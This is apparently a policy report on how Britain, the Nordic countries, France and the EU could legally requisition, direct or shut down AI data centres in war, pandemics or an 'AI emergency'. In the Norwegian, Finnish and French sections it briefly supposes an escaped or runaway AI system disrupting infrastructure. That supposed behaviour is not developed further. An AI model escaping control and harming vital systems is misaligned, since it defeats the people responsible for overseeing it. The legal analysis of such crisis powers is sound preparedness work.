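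A court would probably hold that Part 2 displaces the prerogative for requisitioning property in Britain in an emergency that meets the Act's definition. The prerogative would still matter where Part 2 doesn't apply. The clearest example is a war like the Falklands War, since fighting over a distant territory might not threaten the security of the United Kingdom itself, and the ships to be requisitioned might be on the other side of the world.

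If the prerogative did survive, owners would have less protection under human rights law than they would against emergency regulations. The Human Rights Act classes prerogative Orders in Council as primary legislation, so judges can declare such an Order incompatible with human rights but can't strike it down on that ground, as they could emergency regulations. They can still review it on ordinary grounds, such as irrationality, and could hold that the prerogative didn't extend to the property.

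### The gap before a war

The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, led by the former NATO secretary general Lord Robertson, argued that ministers need the means to respond "before crisis becomes war" and that existing legal frameworks "lack the flexibility" for this. It recommended a Defence Readiness Bill with "powers in reserve" (reproduced in House of Lords Library, 2026). Parliament would approve these powers in peacetime, and ministers would use them only if a crisis escalated towards a war involving Britain or its allies.

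The review suggested that the bill could help ensure that the armed forces had enough services and resources, and access to critical national infrastructure. It also proposed plans to mobilise private and commercial assets. One example was finding commercial alternatives to RAF Brize Norton, the air force's largest station, if it became unavailable. Another was the Ministry of Defence's existing agreement with Associated British Ports for wider use of its sites. That agreement is an ordinary deal, so "mobilise" evidently doesn't have to mean requisition.

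The review was right about the gap, because emergency regulations are hard to justify during months of sabotage, threats and troop movements, which is when a government would want to reserve computing capacity. Mason's broader claim that Britain has no legal powers to control and prioritise critical national infrastructure is overstated, given Part 2 and the sector statutes for railways and aviation, but it is much closer to the truth for computing.

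### A bill that keeps slipping

The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations on publication in June 2025. The next day it told the Lords the bill would arrive "some time at the beginning of 2026". By the end of June, the defence minister Luke Pollard was saying it would probably come in a later session.

Drafting of the Defence Readiness Bill had not begun in December 2025, judging by Pollard's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). In March 2026 he said only that legislation would come "when Parliamentary time allows" (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). On 20 April a minister told the Lords that "we are drafting" the bill (Parallel Parliament, *Civil Preparedness for War Debate*, 2026), but the same day Pollard wrote more cautiously that the department was working to develop measures.

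The King's Speech of 13 May, which set out the government's legislative programme, omitted the bill. Robertson called this a "major failing". The Conservatives tabled an amendment regretting the bill's absence, and their defence spokesman joked that the defence readiness bill was not ready (Westminster Brief, *Defence Readiness*, 2026). On 1 June, when an MP asked for a date, Pollard complained that all the MP wanted was a timetable (Westminster Brief, *Defence Readiness Legislation*, 2026).

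On 21 May, Damian Johnson, the Ministry of Defence official leading the work, told the National Resilience Committee that dozens of teams were working on the bill and denied that it was late. But he also referred to what it would do "if it is secured and brought forward", so it evidently didn't yet have a guaranteed place in the parliamentary timetable. He said the government would test its defence plans in a large NATO exercise in 2027, then refine them and bring forward any legislation required. If ministers follow that order, a bill before late 2027 looks unlikely.

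Changes of minister have since added to the uncertainty. The Defence Secretary, John Healey, resigned in June over defence spending, and Dan Jarvis succeeded him. In July both the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary were replaced, as Thomas (2026) reported in *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary*. By late September Wes Streeting held the post, and his speech, *Wes Streeting addresses conference for the first time as Defence Secretary* (2026), set out plans for defence procurement and support for Ukraine. He inherited a commitment to introduce a bill during this parliament, which can run until the summer of 2029, but his predecessors had published neither a draft nor a date.

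Pollard has pointed to readiness measures in the separate Armed Forces Bill, whose subjects include reserve forces, military housing and the disciplinary system, according to the government's *Armed Forces Bill 2026* page. That bill is not a substitute for the Defence Readiness Bill, because calling up more reservists would not give the government access to a private company's chips.

### Would the bill cover data centres?

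Neither the review's recommendation nor Johnson's account of the powers under consideration mentions data centres, but the general terms in both could easily include them. Johnson listed "sufficient supply of services" and access to critical national infrastructure, and the government has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024. A bill drafted in those terms would cover data centres unless it deliberately excluded them.

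The meaning of "access" is much less clear. It could be a right to enter a site, a right to buy capacity ahead of other customers, or full requisition. For an American cloud company, a duty to sell the Ministry of Defence a tenth of a cluster at the market price would be a nuisance, but soldiers taking over the control plane would threaten its whole business in Britain. Ministers have not indicated which they have in mind, what would trigger the powers, or how they would pay. Nor have they addressed model weights or services run from abroad.

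Ministers also have not decided whether the bill will apply outside war. Lord Harris, who chairs the independent National Preparedness Commission, wants a combined national resilience and defence readiness bill. In a July 2026 Lords debate, published by Westminster Brief, he argued that the same framework should be ready for pandemics, extreme weather and hostile acts below the threshold of war. His version could cover a vaccine researcher's need for chips and probably an AI emergency. The review's narrower version would leave pandemics to existing law and help with an AI emergency only if it was part of an escalation towards war.

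Harris's bill would fill more gaps but would be harder to pass, because giving ministers power over private property seems more reasonable when an enemy is massing troops than during a heatwave. One compromise would be to put the defence and civil powers in one Act with separate triggers, and to limit the civil powers to buying capacity and directing operators.

If war began before the bill became law, ministers could try to repeat August 1939, when Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a day. Parliament could still move that fast, but officials had prepared the 1939 legislation well in advance, and it dealt with kinds of property that the government had requisitioned a generation earlier. British officials have never requisitioned a computing cluster, and a clause drafted overnight could easily let ministers take the building and the chips but not obtain the passwords needed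 to use them.

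## Requisition and preparedness laws in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark

Norway made its wartime requisition powers permanent, whereas Britain let its own expire. On 9 April 1940, the day Germany invaded, the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget) gave the government broad authority to act, which it used from exile in London for the rest of the war. Ministers later wanted such powers written into law in advance, in case Stortinget could not meet the next time. Sweden, Finland and Denmark also have standing emergency laws.

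In a war, Norway and Sweden would have to improvise far less than Britain to take a foreign company's servers. This would be harder in peacetime, because a pandemic falls outside their main requisition laws, and an AI emergency with no hostile state behind it probably does too. Finland's main act is more useful in peacetime, but it gives the government only the powers its drafters thought to list.

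### Norway's laws for war and the threat of war

Norway's Emergency Preparedness Act of 1950 (*beredskapsloven*) applies when the country is at war, when war threatens, or when its independence or security is in danger. According to the drafting history, the last condition means much the same as a threat of war. Its wording looks broader, and some people in 1950 feared that it would give the government too much power too early.

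A government-appointed committee concluded in *Beredskapslovgivningen i lys av endrede forsvars- og sikkerhetspolitiske rammebetingelser* (Norges offentlige utredninger, 1995) that two kinds of situation meet the trigger. One is an imminent danger of an international armed conflict that could affect Norway or a NATO ally, so a threat to Estonia might be enough. The other is a threat to fundamental Norwegian interests in a crisis with some military and international character. Peacetime disasters and isolated acts of terrorism or sabotage don't qualify.

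The Norwegian government has since read the same words more broadly. *Høringsnotat om endringer i sivilbeskyttelsesloven*, its consultation paper from January 2024, treats war and security crises as the phrase's core meaning, but adds that threats to public safety can sometimes be serious and extensive enough to endanger the country's independence or security.

On that reading, an AI system that had knocked out the power grid and card payments for weeks could trigger the act even without a known enemy. The committee's reading would probably rule this out unless ministers suspected a foreign state. I expect ministers would win that argument in the first week of a real crisis, since the committee itself thought they would have wide discretion to judge whether the conditions were met. A pandemic fits the act much less well. In March 2020 the government asked Stortinget for a new temporary law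 instead of relying on the 1950 act.

Under the requisition power in section 15, the government can demand ownership of, or other control over, "movables of every kind, including electric power". For land and buildings, it can demand only a right of use or similar control. Norway could therefore take ownership of the chips in a foreign company's data centre, but not of the building.

Servers are plainly movables, but a computing service isn't, and on an ordinary reading neither is data. The drafters evidently thought they had to mention electricity, which suggests they didn't expect "movables" to cover everything valuable. Section 15 has no express rule for software or model weights, though Norwegian law does have one for inventions. WIPO's *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities* reproduces section 70 of the Patents Act, which lets the government take over the right to an invention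 in war, danger of war or a related crisis.

Because Section 15 mentions electricity, it also works as a shutdown power. The government could stop a data centre by requisitioning the electricity the centre had contracted to buy, and nobody would have to enter the building or understand the machines.

The government makes its demand in writing and gives a receipt afterwards. The person who receives the demand must help to make "vehicles, goods and the like" available at a stated place, and the police can assist. Anyone who refuses or obstructs risks a fine or up to three years in prison, compared with a maximum of three months under British emergency regulations. Section 15 sets no time limit and requires no vote in the Storting. Its main limit is that the requisition must be necessary to protect important public interests.

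Section 3 could fill the gap for computing services. If waiting would be dangerous, the government can make regulations that have the force of law and can depart from existing Acts. Their permitted purposes include protecting national security, public health and supplies, and making use of the country's resources. The government must inform Stortinget as soon as possible, and summon it at once if it isn't sitting. Stortinget can repeal the regulations at any time. If they are still in force 30 days after Stortinget was informed, the government must turn them into a bill.

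Norwegian regulations under section 3 do not need parliamentary approval to stay in force, unlike British emergency regulations, which lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days. Unless the government or the Storting repeals them earlier, the Norwegian regulations lapse only when the first ordinary Storting to convene after they were made is dissolved. That could be many months away, which makes a large difference to a company hoping parliament will intervene.

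The other wartime law is the Act on Military Requisitions of 1951 (*rekvisisjonsloven*), which the armed forces use for their own needs. It covers both equipment and services, so it suits computing better than section 15. The armed forces also depend on it financially because, according to Norges offentlige utredninger, they can save money in peacetime by investing only in what civilian society couldn't supply in a crisis. Civilian AI chips are a good example, since no defence ministry wants to buy a large cluster and leave it idle until a war.

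Officials prepare these requisitions in advance. Militarnyi's *Norway Warns Citizens of Possible Confiscation of Property in Case of War* reported that thousands of Norwegians would receive letters warning that the state might take their homes, cars, boats or equipment in a war. The headline's "confiscation" is wrong, because these are requisitions. The letters for 2026 are valid for a year, and about two-thirds are renewals, according to UNITED24 Media's *Norway Quietly Activates Wartime Playbook as Security Threats Mount in the North*. They have no practical effect in peacetime, but a company that had received one would know whom to contact.

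### Norway's laws for peacetime crises

In peacetime, Norway has several narrower laws rather than a single counterpart to the 1950 act. A ministry would have to determine which of them apply to a given crisis.

| Law | War or threat of war | Peacetime crisis | Most likely use on a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Preparedness Act 1950 | Yes | Only if national security is in danger | Taking servers, electricity or the use of a building |
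| Act on Military Requisitions 1951 | Yes | Preparation only | Taking equipment or services for the armed forces |
| Health Preparedness Act 2000 | Yes | Yes, if the government decides | Obtaining property for the health service |
| Civil Protection Act 2010 | Yes | Yes | Taking property or rights for civil protection |
| Business Preparedness Act 2011 | Yes | Yes | Putting some customers' work first |
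| Security Act 2018 | Yes | Yes | Stopping a dangerous activity |
| Electronic Communications Act 2024 | Yes | Yes | Standing duties on security and preparedness |

The Civil Protection Act has the widest requisition clause. Section 25, in the English text of Lovdata's *Civil Protection and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2010), lets the ministry demand ownership or use of real property, electricity, and "rights and movable property of any kind". The corresponding clause of the 1950 act does not include the word "rights". That word could cover a tenant's contractual right to use somebody else's chips, like the one Microsoft has at Narvik.

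An AI emergency would also meet the act's definition of an adverse event, which is any abnormal event that has harmed or may harm life, health, the environment, material assets or critical infrastructure. Because the definition covers events that may cause harm, the government could act before the damage was done.

The act's weak point as a basis for requisitioning computing assets is the narrow range of purposes it allows. The ministry can requisition only what it needs to carry out the act's provisions, which mostly cover warning and evacuating people, running shelters, rescue work and municipal preparedness. The act is also limited to non-military measures. Running evacuation models on a requisitioned cluster would fit these purposes, but a six-month search for a vaccine would be hard to justify.

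Section 5, a lesser-known provision, applies in acute danger. It lets the leader of a Civil Defence operation on the spot require people to help and to make buildings and equipment available. The leader must be protecting something worth more than what the intervention puts at risk, and the Civil Defence must be unable to cope alone. No minister has to sign the order, so this might be the fastest lawful way to get a locked data hall opened.

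Section 26 lets authorities prepare for requisition in peacetime. They can select property, inspect it, demand information from the owner, and have it "improved or otherwise altered" to suit its intended use. For a cluster, that could mean installing a separate login system for government use in a crisis. An American cloud company would fight such an order hard, and could reasonably argue that the drafters had buildings and vehicles in mind.

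The Health Preparedness Act is better suited to a pandemic, since it has its own requisition power and the government can activate it in peacetime. Its purpose is to protect life and health and keep health services running, so requisitioning computing time would be easy to justify for a hospital but harder to justify for a drug company's research.

The Business Preparedness Act serves more to direct companies than to take their property. It replaced a 1956 supply act whose powers, Stortinget noted when it considered the change, were tied to defence preparations and the 1950 act. The new act also applies "in peacetime". It covers crises with major consequences for access to goods and services, and aims to secure their "necessary prioritisation and redistribution" through cooperation between authorities and businesses, with special measures where needed. It also provides for the needs of Norwegian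 and allied forces.

The act covers "services", which include computing time. If a pandemic left every AI chip in Norway fully booked, the act would be well suited to an order putting the health institute's work first. But it applies only when a crisis affects supplies, so an AI system that misbehaved without disrupting the market for computing wouldn't trigger it.

For that case the government would probably turn to the Security Act. Lovdata's *Act relating to national security (Security Act)* (2018) is intended to protect sovereignty, democratic government and other national security interests, and to "prevent, detect and counter" threatening activities. Section 2-5 gives the King in Council, meaning the full government, a reserve power to make the decisions needed to stop an activity that poses a more than insignificant risk to those interests, even if the activity is otherwise legal.

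In March 2021, the government used the reserve power to stop the British company Rolls-Royce from selling Bergen Engines, a Norwegian engine maker, to a Russian-controlled company. Norway has therefore already overridden a commercial decision by an ally's company on security grounds. Amendments in 2023 increased the government's powers, partly by requiring notice of more foreign investments, according to Chambers' *Crisis Management 2025* (2025).

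Section 2-5 could support an order to switch off a cluster, disconnect it from the internet or suspend a model. It is a poor basis for obtaining compute, because its purpose is to prevent threats. A minister who wanted the chips for the army's calculations would have to argue that using them would prevent a threat, and a court ought to be sceptical.

Norway's Electronic Communications Act, in force since January 2025, is the only one of these laws that explicitly covers data centres. Operators must register with the communications authority, Nkom, and maintain adequate security and preparedness. These duties make a site more likely to keep running in a crisis, and the government knows from the registration who is in charge of it. But because the definition of a data centre service excludes cloud computing, the duties may cover only power, cooling and physical access.

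### Full compensation, and what it leaves out

Section 105 of the Norwegian constitution entitles anyone who must surrender movable or immovable property for public use to "full compensation". It makes no exception for foreigners or for war. Owners therefore start from a better position under a Norwegian requisition than under British emergency regulations, which can expressly provide for no compensation.

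The constitutional guarantee of compensation covers property that owners must surrender. When the government only restricts what owners may do with their property, Norwegian law has traditionally given them much less, and often nothing. The choice of legal power could therefore make a large financial difference. If Norway took a company's chips for six months, the company would have a constitutional claim to compensation. It might lose just as much under a Security Act order to leave the same chips switched off for six months, but have no comparable claim.

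Under the 1950 act, if the parties can't agree on compensation, a formal valuation sets the amount. The government can instead set standard rates for some kinds of property, but it has not set one for AI chips. It can take the property before paying for it, and even before the price is settled.

### Ordering the Narvik site to work for the armed forces

Suppose that in March 2028 Russia masses troops near Norway's northern border and somebody cuts several undersea cables. The government concludes that war threatens. The armed forces want 3,000 AI chips for six months to analyse satellite images and sonar recordings. Nscale's campus at Narvik, where Microsoft is the tenant, has enough chips.

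The trigger would cause little difficulty, because the drafters of 1950 had a military build-up on the border in mind. The government would still be wise to record its reasons, including why it couldn't rent the capacity. Microsoft might well agree to give up a tenth of its chips for a good price, and reaching an agreement would be quicker than arguing over the wording of the statute.

If Microsoft or Nscale refused, the 1951 act would be the best basis for the order. Taking only the equipment would give the army 3,000 chips that it did not know how to run, so it would do better to requisition the service. The government could add a section 15 demand for the hall and the electricity, so that nobody could block the order by claiming that the power belonged to another customer.

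The order would have to cover at least three companies, so naming only "the data centre" would not be enough. Nscale owns the hardware, Nordscale Operations runs the site, and Microsoft may control the accounts used to choose whose work the chips run. Besides counting the chips, the receipt should record their serial numbers, their condition and how they were connected, since all three could be in dispute when Norway returned the chips.

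In 2025, Norway partly addressed the separate problem of securing technicians. The government's November 2024 bill followed up advice that the state should be able to order citizens and companies to help in a crisis. The resulting chapter of the Civil Protection Act allows regulations requiring people aged 18 to 72 to stay in a job or take one. It applies when Norway is at war, when war threatens or when its independence is in danger. The consultation paper also included danger to "security", but the English text does not, so the final trigger seems narrower than the one first proposed.

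The government would have to notify Stortinget of the regulations, normally 48 hours before they took effect. Each set could last up to three months, so six months at Narvik would require two. The duty can apply only to Norwegian citizens and others with a connection to Norway, so it would cover technicians who live nearby but not an engineer in London or Seattle.

Nobody can be compelled to do work that international law regards as direct participation in hostilities, which could also matter a lot for military AI. Replacing a failed cooling pump almost certainly doesn't count as direct participation. Keeping a system running while it selects targets for missiles might, and a technician who refused to do it would have a serious defence.

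The cost of hiring the chips is easier to estimate. Running 3,000 chips around the clock for 182 days gives 13.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $39 million at an assumed market rent of $3 per chip-hour. The rent could go to Nscale or Microsoft, depending on their contract, and Microsoft would also want compensation for customers it had failed to serve. Norway could start using the chips before these claims were settled.

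Neither section 15 nor necessity sets an end date for the arrangement. If the Russian troops withdrew in May, Nscale could argue that the army no longer needed the chips, but it would have to persuade the government or a court. A government that wanted its allies' companies to keep investing in Norway would do better to write a return date into the order.

The army could do much of the preparation for a requisition now, and a letter to Nscale, a list of contacts and one rehearsal would cost little. Norges offentlige utredninger recommended planning requisitions in advance as far as possible because they work better that way. In a later white paper, the Norwegian Government expected both Norwegian and allied forces to need particular support from civilian sectors in a war, and promised fixed procedures for telling those sectors what the military needs.

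### Sweden: services are covered, peacetime is not

Sweden's Requisition Act of 1978 (*förfogandelagen*) applies automatically if Sweden is at war. The government can also activate it when there is a danger of war, or in extraordinary conditions caused by a war elsewhere. It can therefore do so long before any attack on Sweden, and a war in the Baltic states that depleted Swedish supplies could be enough. A pandemic couldn't trigger the Act, nor could a runaway AI system unconnected to a war.

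The Requisition Act works alongside "heightened alert" (*höjd beredskap*), the legal state that puts Swedish authorities on a war footing. Under a preparedness ordinance in Svensk författningssamling (2009), the official statute book, a general preparedness alarm brought the whole act into force immediately, so civil servants would not have to wait for a separate decision about each section.

Swedish requisition rules expressly mention services. Svensk författningssamling (2019) sets out who decides on requisitions for anyone other than the armed forces. Transport, real property and radio installations each have their own authorities, and a final category covers other property "and services" (*och tjänster*). Radio is listed separately because it was the sensitive technology of the 1970s. Servers fall under other property, and computing time is a service in any ordinary sense, though the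 text doesn't name computing or data.

This division of labour would complicate an order for a whole site. Suppose a Swedish region wanted to run its hospitals' systems on servers at Meta's data centre in Luleå. The county administrative board would decide about the building, but the government would have to designate a municipality, region or agency to decide about the servers and the computing service. If it hadn't done so before the crisis, the hospitals would have to wait for the designation.

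Section 7, as amended by Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i förfogandelagen (1978:262)* (2019), normally requires a requisition to be directed at a particular owner or holder of the property. A holder can include a tenant that has the machines without owning them. In war and some other situations, the government can requisition from everyone who has a certain kind of property. For example, it could requisition from every operator in Sweden with more than 1,000 AI chips without first identifying them all.

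Section 7 also mentions a ban on disposing of property (*dispositionsförbud*). The ban could be valuable for chips, which an owner could otherwise sell or ship abroad while officials decided whether to take them. It would be much less effective for a file that the owner could copy in minutes.

Sweden also prepares for requisition in peacetime. *Författningssamling för totalförsvaret i urval*, a list of total defence laws from the industry group Energiföretagen Sverige, includes an ordinance on selecting property in advance for defence needs and a 1992 act on removing and destroying useful property to keep it from the enemy. A large AI cluster near a front line would be an obvious candidate for removal or destruction, so a foreign owner in Sweden has to consider permanent loss of the machines as well as temporary requisition.

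The Swedish constitution guarantees "full compensation for the loss" to people whom the state forces to give up property. Valuation boards deal with disputed amounts. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förfogandeförordningen (1978:558)* (2025), the new Swedish civil defence agency keeps a list of experts for these boards and revises it every two years. It is unclear whether anyone on the list can value a used AI cluster, and a valuation error could involve a lot of money because the price of a chip can change greatly in two years.

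Sweden's requisition powers have a gap in peacetime. In April 2020 the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, had to pass temporary pandemic powers, including one to redistribute medical supplies from private companies. They expired unused at the end of June. In 2023 a parliamentary committee proposed that the constitution should give the government more room to make rules in serious peacetime crises. Amending the constitution takes two identical votes with a general election in between, so Sweden can't close the gap this way during an emergency. To obtain compute for a pandemic, the government would probably rely on ordinary legislation, passed quickly.

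### Finland: the best trigger for an AI emergency

Finland's Emergency Powers Act of 2011 (*valmiuslaki*) covers war and peace in one law. It applies in listed "emergency conditions", which include an armed attack or the serious threat of one, a particularly serious threat to the population's livelihood or the economy, a major disaster, and a dangerous infectious disease with comparable effects. A severe pandemic can therefore qualify without the government having to present it as a threat to national security.

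In July 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Parliament added a further condition to deal with hybrid threats. It covers threats to functions such as public decision-making, energy, payments and transport, and to the information systems and communications services that support them. The effects must be grave, such as paralysing vital functions on a large scale.

An AI-driven cyberattack fits this condition better than it fits any of the Norwegian or Swedish wartime triggers. The cause doesn't have to be a foreign state, so an escaped AI system could qualify if it endangered vital functions badly enough, though a worrying laboratory test would not.

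Once it has declared an emergency, the Finnish government can activate only the powers that the act already lists, whereas British emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do. The scope of each chapter of the Finnish act therefore matters a great deal.

The chapter on electronic information and communications systems mainly covers keeping networks and services working through binding orders to the companies that provide them. It would help a ministry that needed a connection restored or prioritised, but it is a much less certain basis for making Google run the government's model at its Hamina data centre. Powers to ration electricity could be more effective for shutting down a cluster.

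Finland's State of Defence Act of 1991 adds stronger wartime measures, including powers over property that the armed forces need. The armed forces would therefore have a better claim to the chips than the health ministry, as in Norway.

Activating emergency powers involves more people in Finland than in Norway. The government and the president must first agree that emergency conditions exist. The government then issues a decree activating particular powers for at most six months at a time, and Parliament decides whether the decree stays in force. In urgent cases, the decree can take effect before Parliament votes.

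Finland showed in 2020 that a government can activate emergency powers quickly. On 16 March the government and the president declared that Covid-19 had created emergency conditions, and by 18 March Parliament had approved the first decrees. The government used these powers mainly to organise health care and staffing, and later to close the borders of Uusimaa, the region around Helsinki, for almost three weeks. The emergency ended in mid-June.

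The episode is encouraging about speed, but it says little about taking technology from foreign companies. Finland was mostly directing its own health service.

The Finnish constitution requires full compensation for expropriation, but it allows temporary exceptions to basic rights in an emergency if they are necessary and compatible with Finland's human rights obligations. Finnish owners therefore have a strong claim, though a less absolute one than the Norwegian text suggests for owners in Norway. The Ministry of Justice began a complete reform of the act in 2022. The act's definition of an emergency is already wide enough to cover AI emergencies, so the useful change would be to add a clear power to obtain or suspend large-scale computing.

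### Denmark: plans first, powers later

Denmark's main preparedness law, the *beredskabslov*, deals mostly with planning and organising rescue services. It requires each minister to plan how to keep vital functions running in their own sector, but gives them no obvious way to make a foreign company hand over a computing cluster. Denmark would more likely use a sector law or pass a new one.

The older Danish approach was to give orders to businesses and settle the cost afterwards. A civil preparedness bill from 1958–59, printed in the parliamentary record Folketingstidende, made the state liable for losses that such orders caused. But a company could not claim costs that it could recover by raising its prices, unless this left it worse off than its competitors. This limit on claims would be relevant to cloud computing, because a company that gave the state a tenth of its chips in a shortage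 might earn back the loss by charging more for the rest.

More recent Danish legislation has focused on resilience. The government created a ministry for preparedness in 2024, and two acts implementing EU rules took effect in July 2025. One covers the resilience of critical organisations and the other covers cybersecurity, including at data centres and cloud companies. Both require operators to manage risks and report incidents, which would help the government learn of problems at a data centre, but neither gives it the power to requisition one.

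Denmark's constitution makes relying on new legislation slightly risky. Section 73 allows the state to take property only under a statute, when the public good requires it, and for "complete compensation". It also lets one-third of the parliament, the Folketing, delay an expropriation bill until after a general election, so in an emergency 60 of its 179 members could delay a bill to take AI chips.

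In practice, a united parliament would be unlikely to do that. The Folketing passed emergency changes to its epidemic law in a single day in March 2020. But a bill aimed at American companies' data centres could be far more divisive, especially if some members doubted that the danger was real. Denmark would be safer settling the question beforehand.

### The four countries compared

Norway has the most complete set of legal powers for armed conflict, though they are spread over several acts. For an AI emergency, Finland has the clearest trigger for using emergency powers, while Norway has the more useful power to stop an activity. None of the four countries has a law written to obtain AI computing in a pandemic.

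| Question | Norway | Sweden | Finland | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | War, threat of war or danger to national security; narrower laws for peacetime | War, danger of war, or extraordinary conditions caused by war | Listed emergencies, including pandemics and grave threats to information systems | Depends on the sector law; a new act may be necessary |
| Who decides? | The government, a ministry or the armed forces | The government, or public bodies it authorises | The government and president, with a vote in Parliament | The responsible minister, or the Folketing through a new act |
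| What does it reach? | Servers, electricity and the use of buildings; services under the military and business laws | Property and services | Only what the listed powers cover; computing services are uncertain | Mainly planning and resilience duties |
| How long does it last? | No fixed limit on requisition; three months for each set of compulsory work rules | While the act is in application | Up to six months for each decree | Depends on the law used |
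| Who reviews it? | The courts; Stortinget can repeal emergency regulations | The courts, with valuation boards for compensation | Parliament and the courts | The courts |
| Who pays? | The state, with full compensation for surrendered property | The state, with full compensation for the loss | The state, with full compensation unless an emergency exception applies | The state, with complete compensation for expropriation |

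## Requisition in France and Germany, and the European Union's crisis powers

Since Parliament rewrote France's requisition law in 2023, the government can requisition people, companies, property and services in peacetime as well as in war, to counter a serious threat, even one that is only foreseeable. France therefore has little of the peacetime gap found in Norwegian and Swedish law. Germany still relies mostly on Cold War laws, and the most useful of them can't normally be used without a parliamentary vote. The European Union can make some companies change the order in which they serve customers, and since August 2026 it has been able to force an AI model off the market, but it can't requisition anything.

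### France: a foreseeable threat is enough

The French Defence Code used to have one requisition system for the armed forces and another for the general needs of the nation. Dupont (2024) explains in *L'indispensable réforme des réquisitions du Code de la défense* that the reform replaced this division with one based on the type and severity of the threat. The reform's sponsors told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that they were making the law simpler and more consistent, but this description understates the change.

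The text that the Sénat adopted in July 2023 contains two powers. The broader one belongs to the Council of Ministers, which the President chairs. It can order requisitions by decree when a "current or foreseeable" threat affects any of the following:

- activities essential to the life of the nation
- the protection of the population
- the country's territory
- the continuity of its institutions

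A threat that could trigger France's defence commitments to other countries also counts.

The other power belongs to the Prime Minister alone. It applies in urgent cases where national defence interests justify it, even if nothing threatens the nation as a whole. According to Dupont, the example discussed in Parliament was recovering a military aircraft damaged at sea. An army that suddenly needed 500 AI chips to analyse intercepted messages would be in a similar position.

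The Council of Ministers could act in a severe pandemic because it threatens the population. An AI emergency would also qualify fairly easily, and earlier than in Britain, because French ministers could plausibly call a threat foreseeable based only on worrying safety tests.

Officials would still have to show that a requisition was strictly proportionate and that no other adequate means was available in time. They must end it as soon as it is no longer necessary. Under a decree of October 2024, they must normally try to reach an agreement first. The requisition title sets no maximum duration and requires no vote in Parliament. The main check is the administrative courts, which aim to rule within 48 hours under an urgent procedure for protecting fundamental freedoms.

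The law is a less natural basis for a shutdown. Ministers can requisition what is "necessary" to counter the threat, and that wording fits a cluster they want to use for cyber defence better than one that is itself the danger. They could argue that taking control of the dangerous machines counters the threat, or they could requisition the operator's services and have it disconnect the machines. I think either approach would probably succeed in a real crisis, but the drafters were evidently thinking about obtaining things the government could use.

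### Which companies France can order

The French government can requisition any company with its registered office in France. This power covers an American cloud company's French subsidiary, but not the parent in Seattle or an Irish sister company that owns the chips.

This limit matters less than it might seem. A requisitioned company must make available all the staff and property "of its operation" and perform the services the authority demands. The wording doesn't clearly require the company to own the property. If the French subsidiary runs the site, the government could order it to use Irish-owned chips for the government's work, though the Irish company could reasonably argue that the order went too far.

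France's requisition rules reach further for individuals, covering anyone on French territory, whatever their nationality, and French citizens who live abroad. A French engineer who ran the cluster's control plane from Seattle would therefore have a legal duty to help, which neither British regulations nor the Norwegian work rules would reliably create. France would struggle to enforce that duty while the engineer stayed in the United States.

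Refusing a requisition order carries up to five years in prison and a €500,000 fine, and French criminal law multiplies the maximum fine by five for companies. A €2.5 million fine is trivial for a large cloud company, so the threat of prison for local managers would matter much more. Officials can also carry out the order themselves. An official who makes an illegal requisition also commits an offence.

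French law has separate requisition rules for satellites, which are its closest equivalent to rules for requisitioning a remotely operated computer. According to Dupont, the state can requisition services that use a space object, or the "temporary transfer" of control over it. The transfer lets the government send the satellite commands, without which it couldn't use it. There is no matching clause for AI clusters, so officials would have to rely on the general duty to provide services and on the compliance of the company that operates the control plane.

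### Freezing chips and rehearsing a handover

The Council of Ministers can freeze movable property before deciding whether to requisition it. The owner or holder must be ready to present it in the same place and condition as on the day of the freeze. A freeze lasts up to 15 days, and the government can renew it once. Like Sweden's ban on disposing of property, a freeze would keep the chips in the country. It might also prohibit wiping the servers, since a wiped server is arguably no longer in the same condition.

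France can also require rehearsals. The Prime Minister can order a survey of people, property and services that the state might requisition, and ministers can then test them for up to five days a year, with 15 days' notice and compensation. Ministers must consider the company's operating needs when planning the tests. A cloud company could use one of those days to show that it could move a fifth of its chips to a government account. These tests are probably the most useful part of the French law for AI, because they would reveal before a crisis that, say, only an engineer in another country could create the account.

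### What France would pay

The French rules on payment favour companies that rent out computing over companies that keep it for themselves. The state normally reimburses only material costs that are direct and certain. But if a company supplies a service it usually sells, the state pays the normal commercial price.

Suppose France requisitioned 2,000 chips for 30 days, which is 1.44 million chip-hours. A cloud company that normally charged €3 per chip-hour would receive €4.32 million. An AI developer that used its chips only to train its own models would have no customer price on which to base a claim. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.5 kilowatts, and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the developer could claim €216,000 for power, plus staff and any other direct costs. The delay to its next model might cost it far more than either sum, but the requisition payment wouldn't cover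 that loss.

The word "normal" could also cause disputes, because the state would presumably offer the pre-crisis price, as under Britain's 1939 compensation rules. The state must separately pay in full for material damage that the requisition directly causes, unless the company caused it.

### Rare use, and the changes of 2026

Dupont lists only five decrees between 1961 and 2022 that opened a right to requisition for the needs of the nation. The first followed the attempted coup by French generals in Algeria, three concerned the evacuation of French citizens from the Gulf and Ivory Coast, and the last covered helicopters for fighting forest fires. France also requisitioned masks during Covid-19 under health law. In 1991 the government requisitioned Air France's services, but the airline made few flights on that basis and did most of its Gulf work under charter contracts. A requisition decree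 may often be most useful for getting the government and the owner to agree on a price.

The French Parliament's *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) created a "state of national security alert". The Council of Ministers can declare it in response to a serious and current threat, and only Parliament can extend it beyond two months. During the alert, the government can require prior authorisation, after a background check, for physical or remote access to the systems of designated operators. These operators are ones whose disruption could gravely harm the economy or society as well as defence or security, which could include a large cloud company.

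The government could use the remote access rule to block an unauthorised administrator abroad from reaching the control plane of a French AI cluster. That wouldn't give French officials control of the cluster, and if all the administrators who understood the system were abroad, refusing them access might cause the cluster to fail. The rule would work better alongside a requisition of the operator's French staff.

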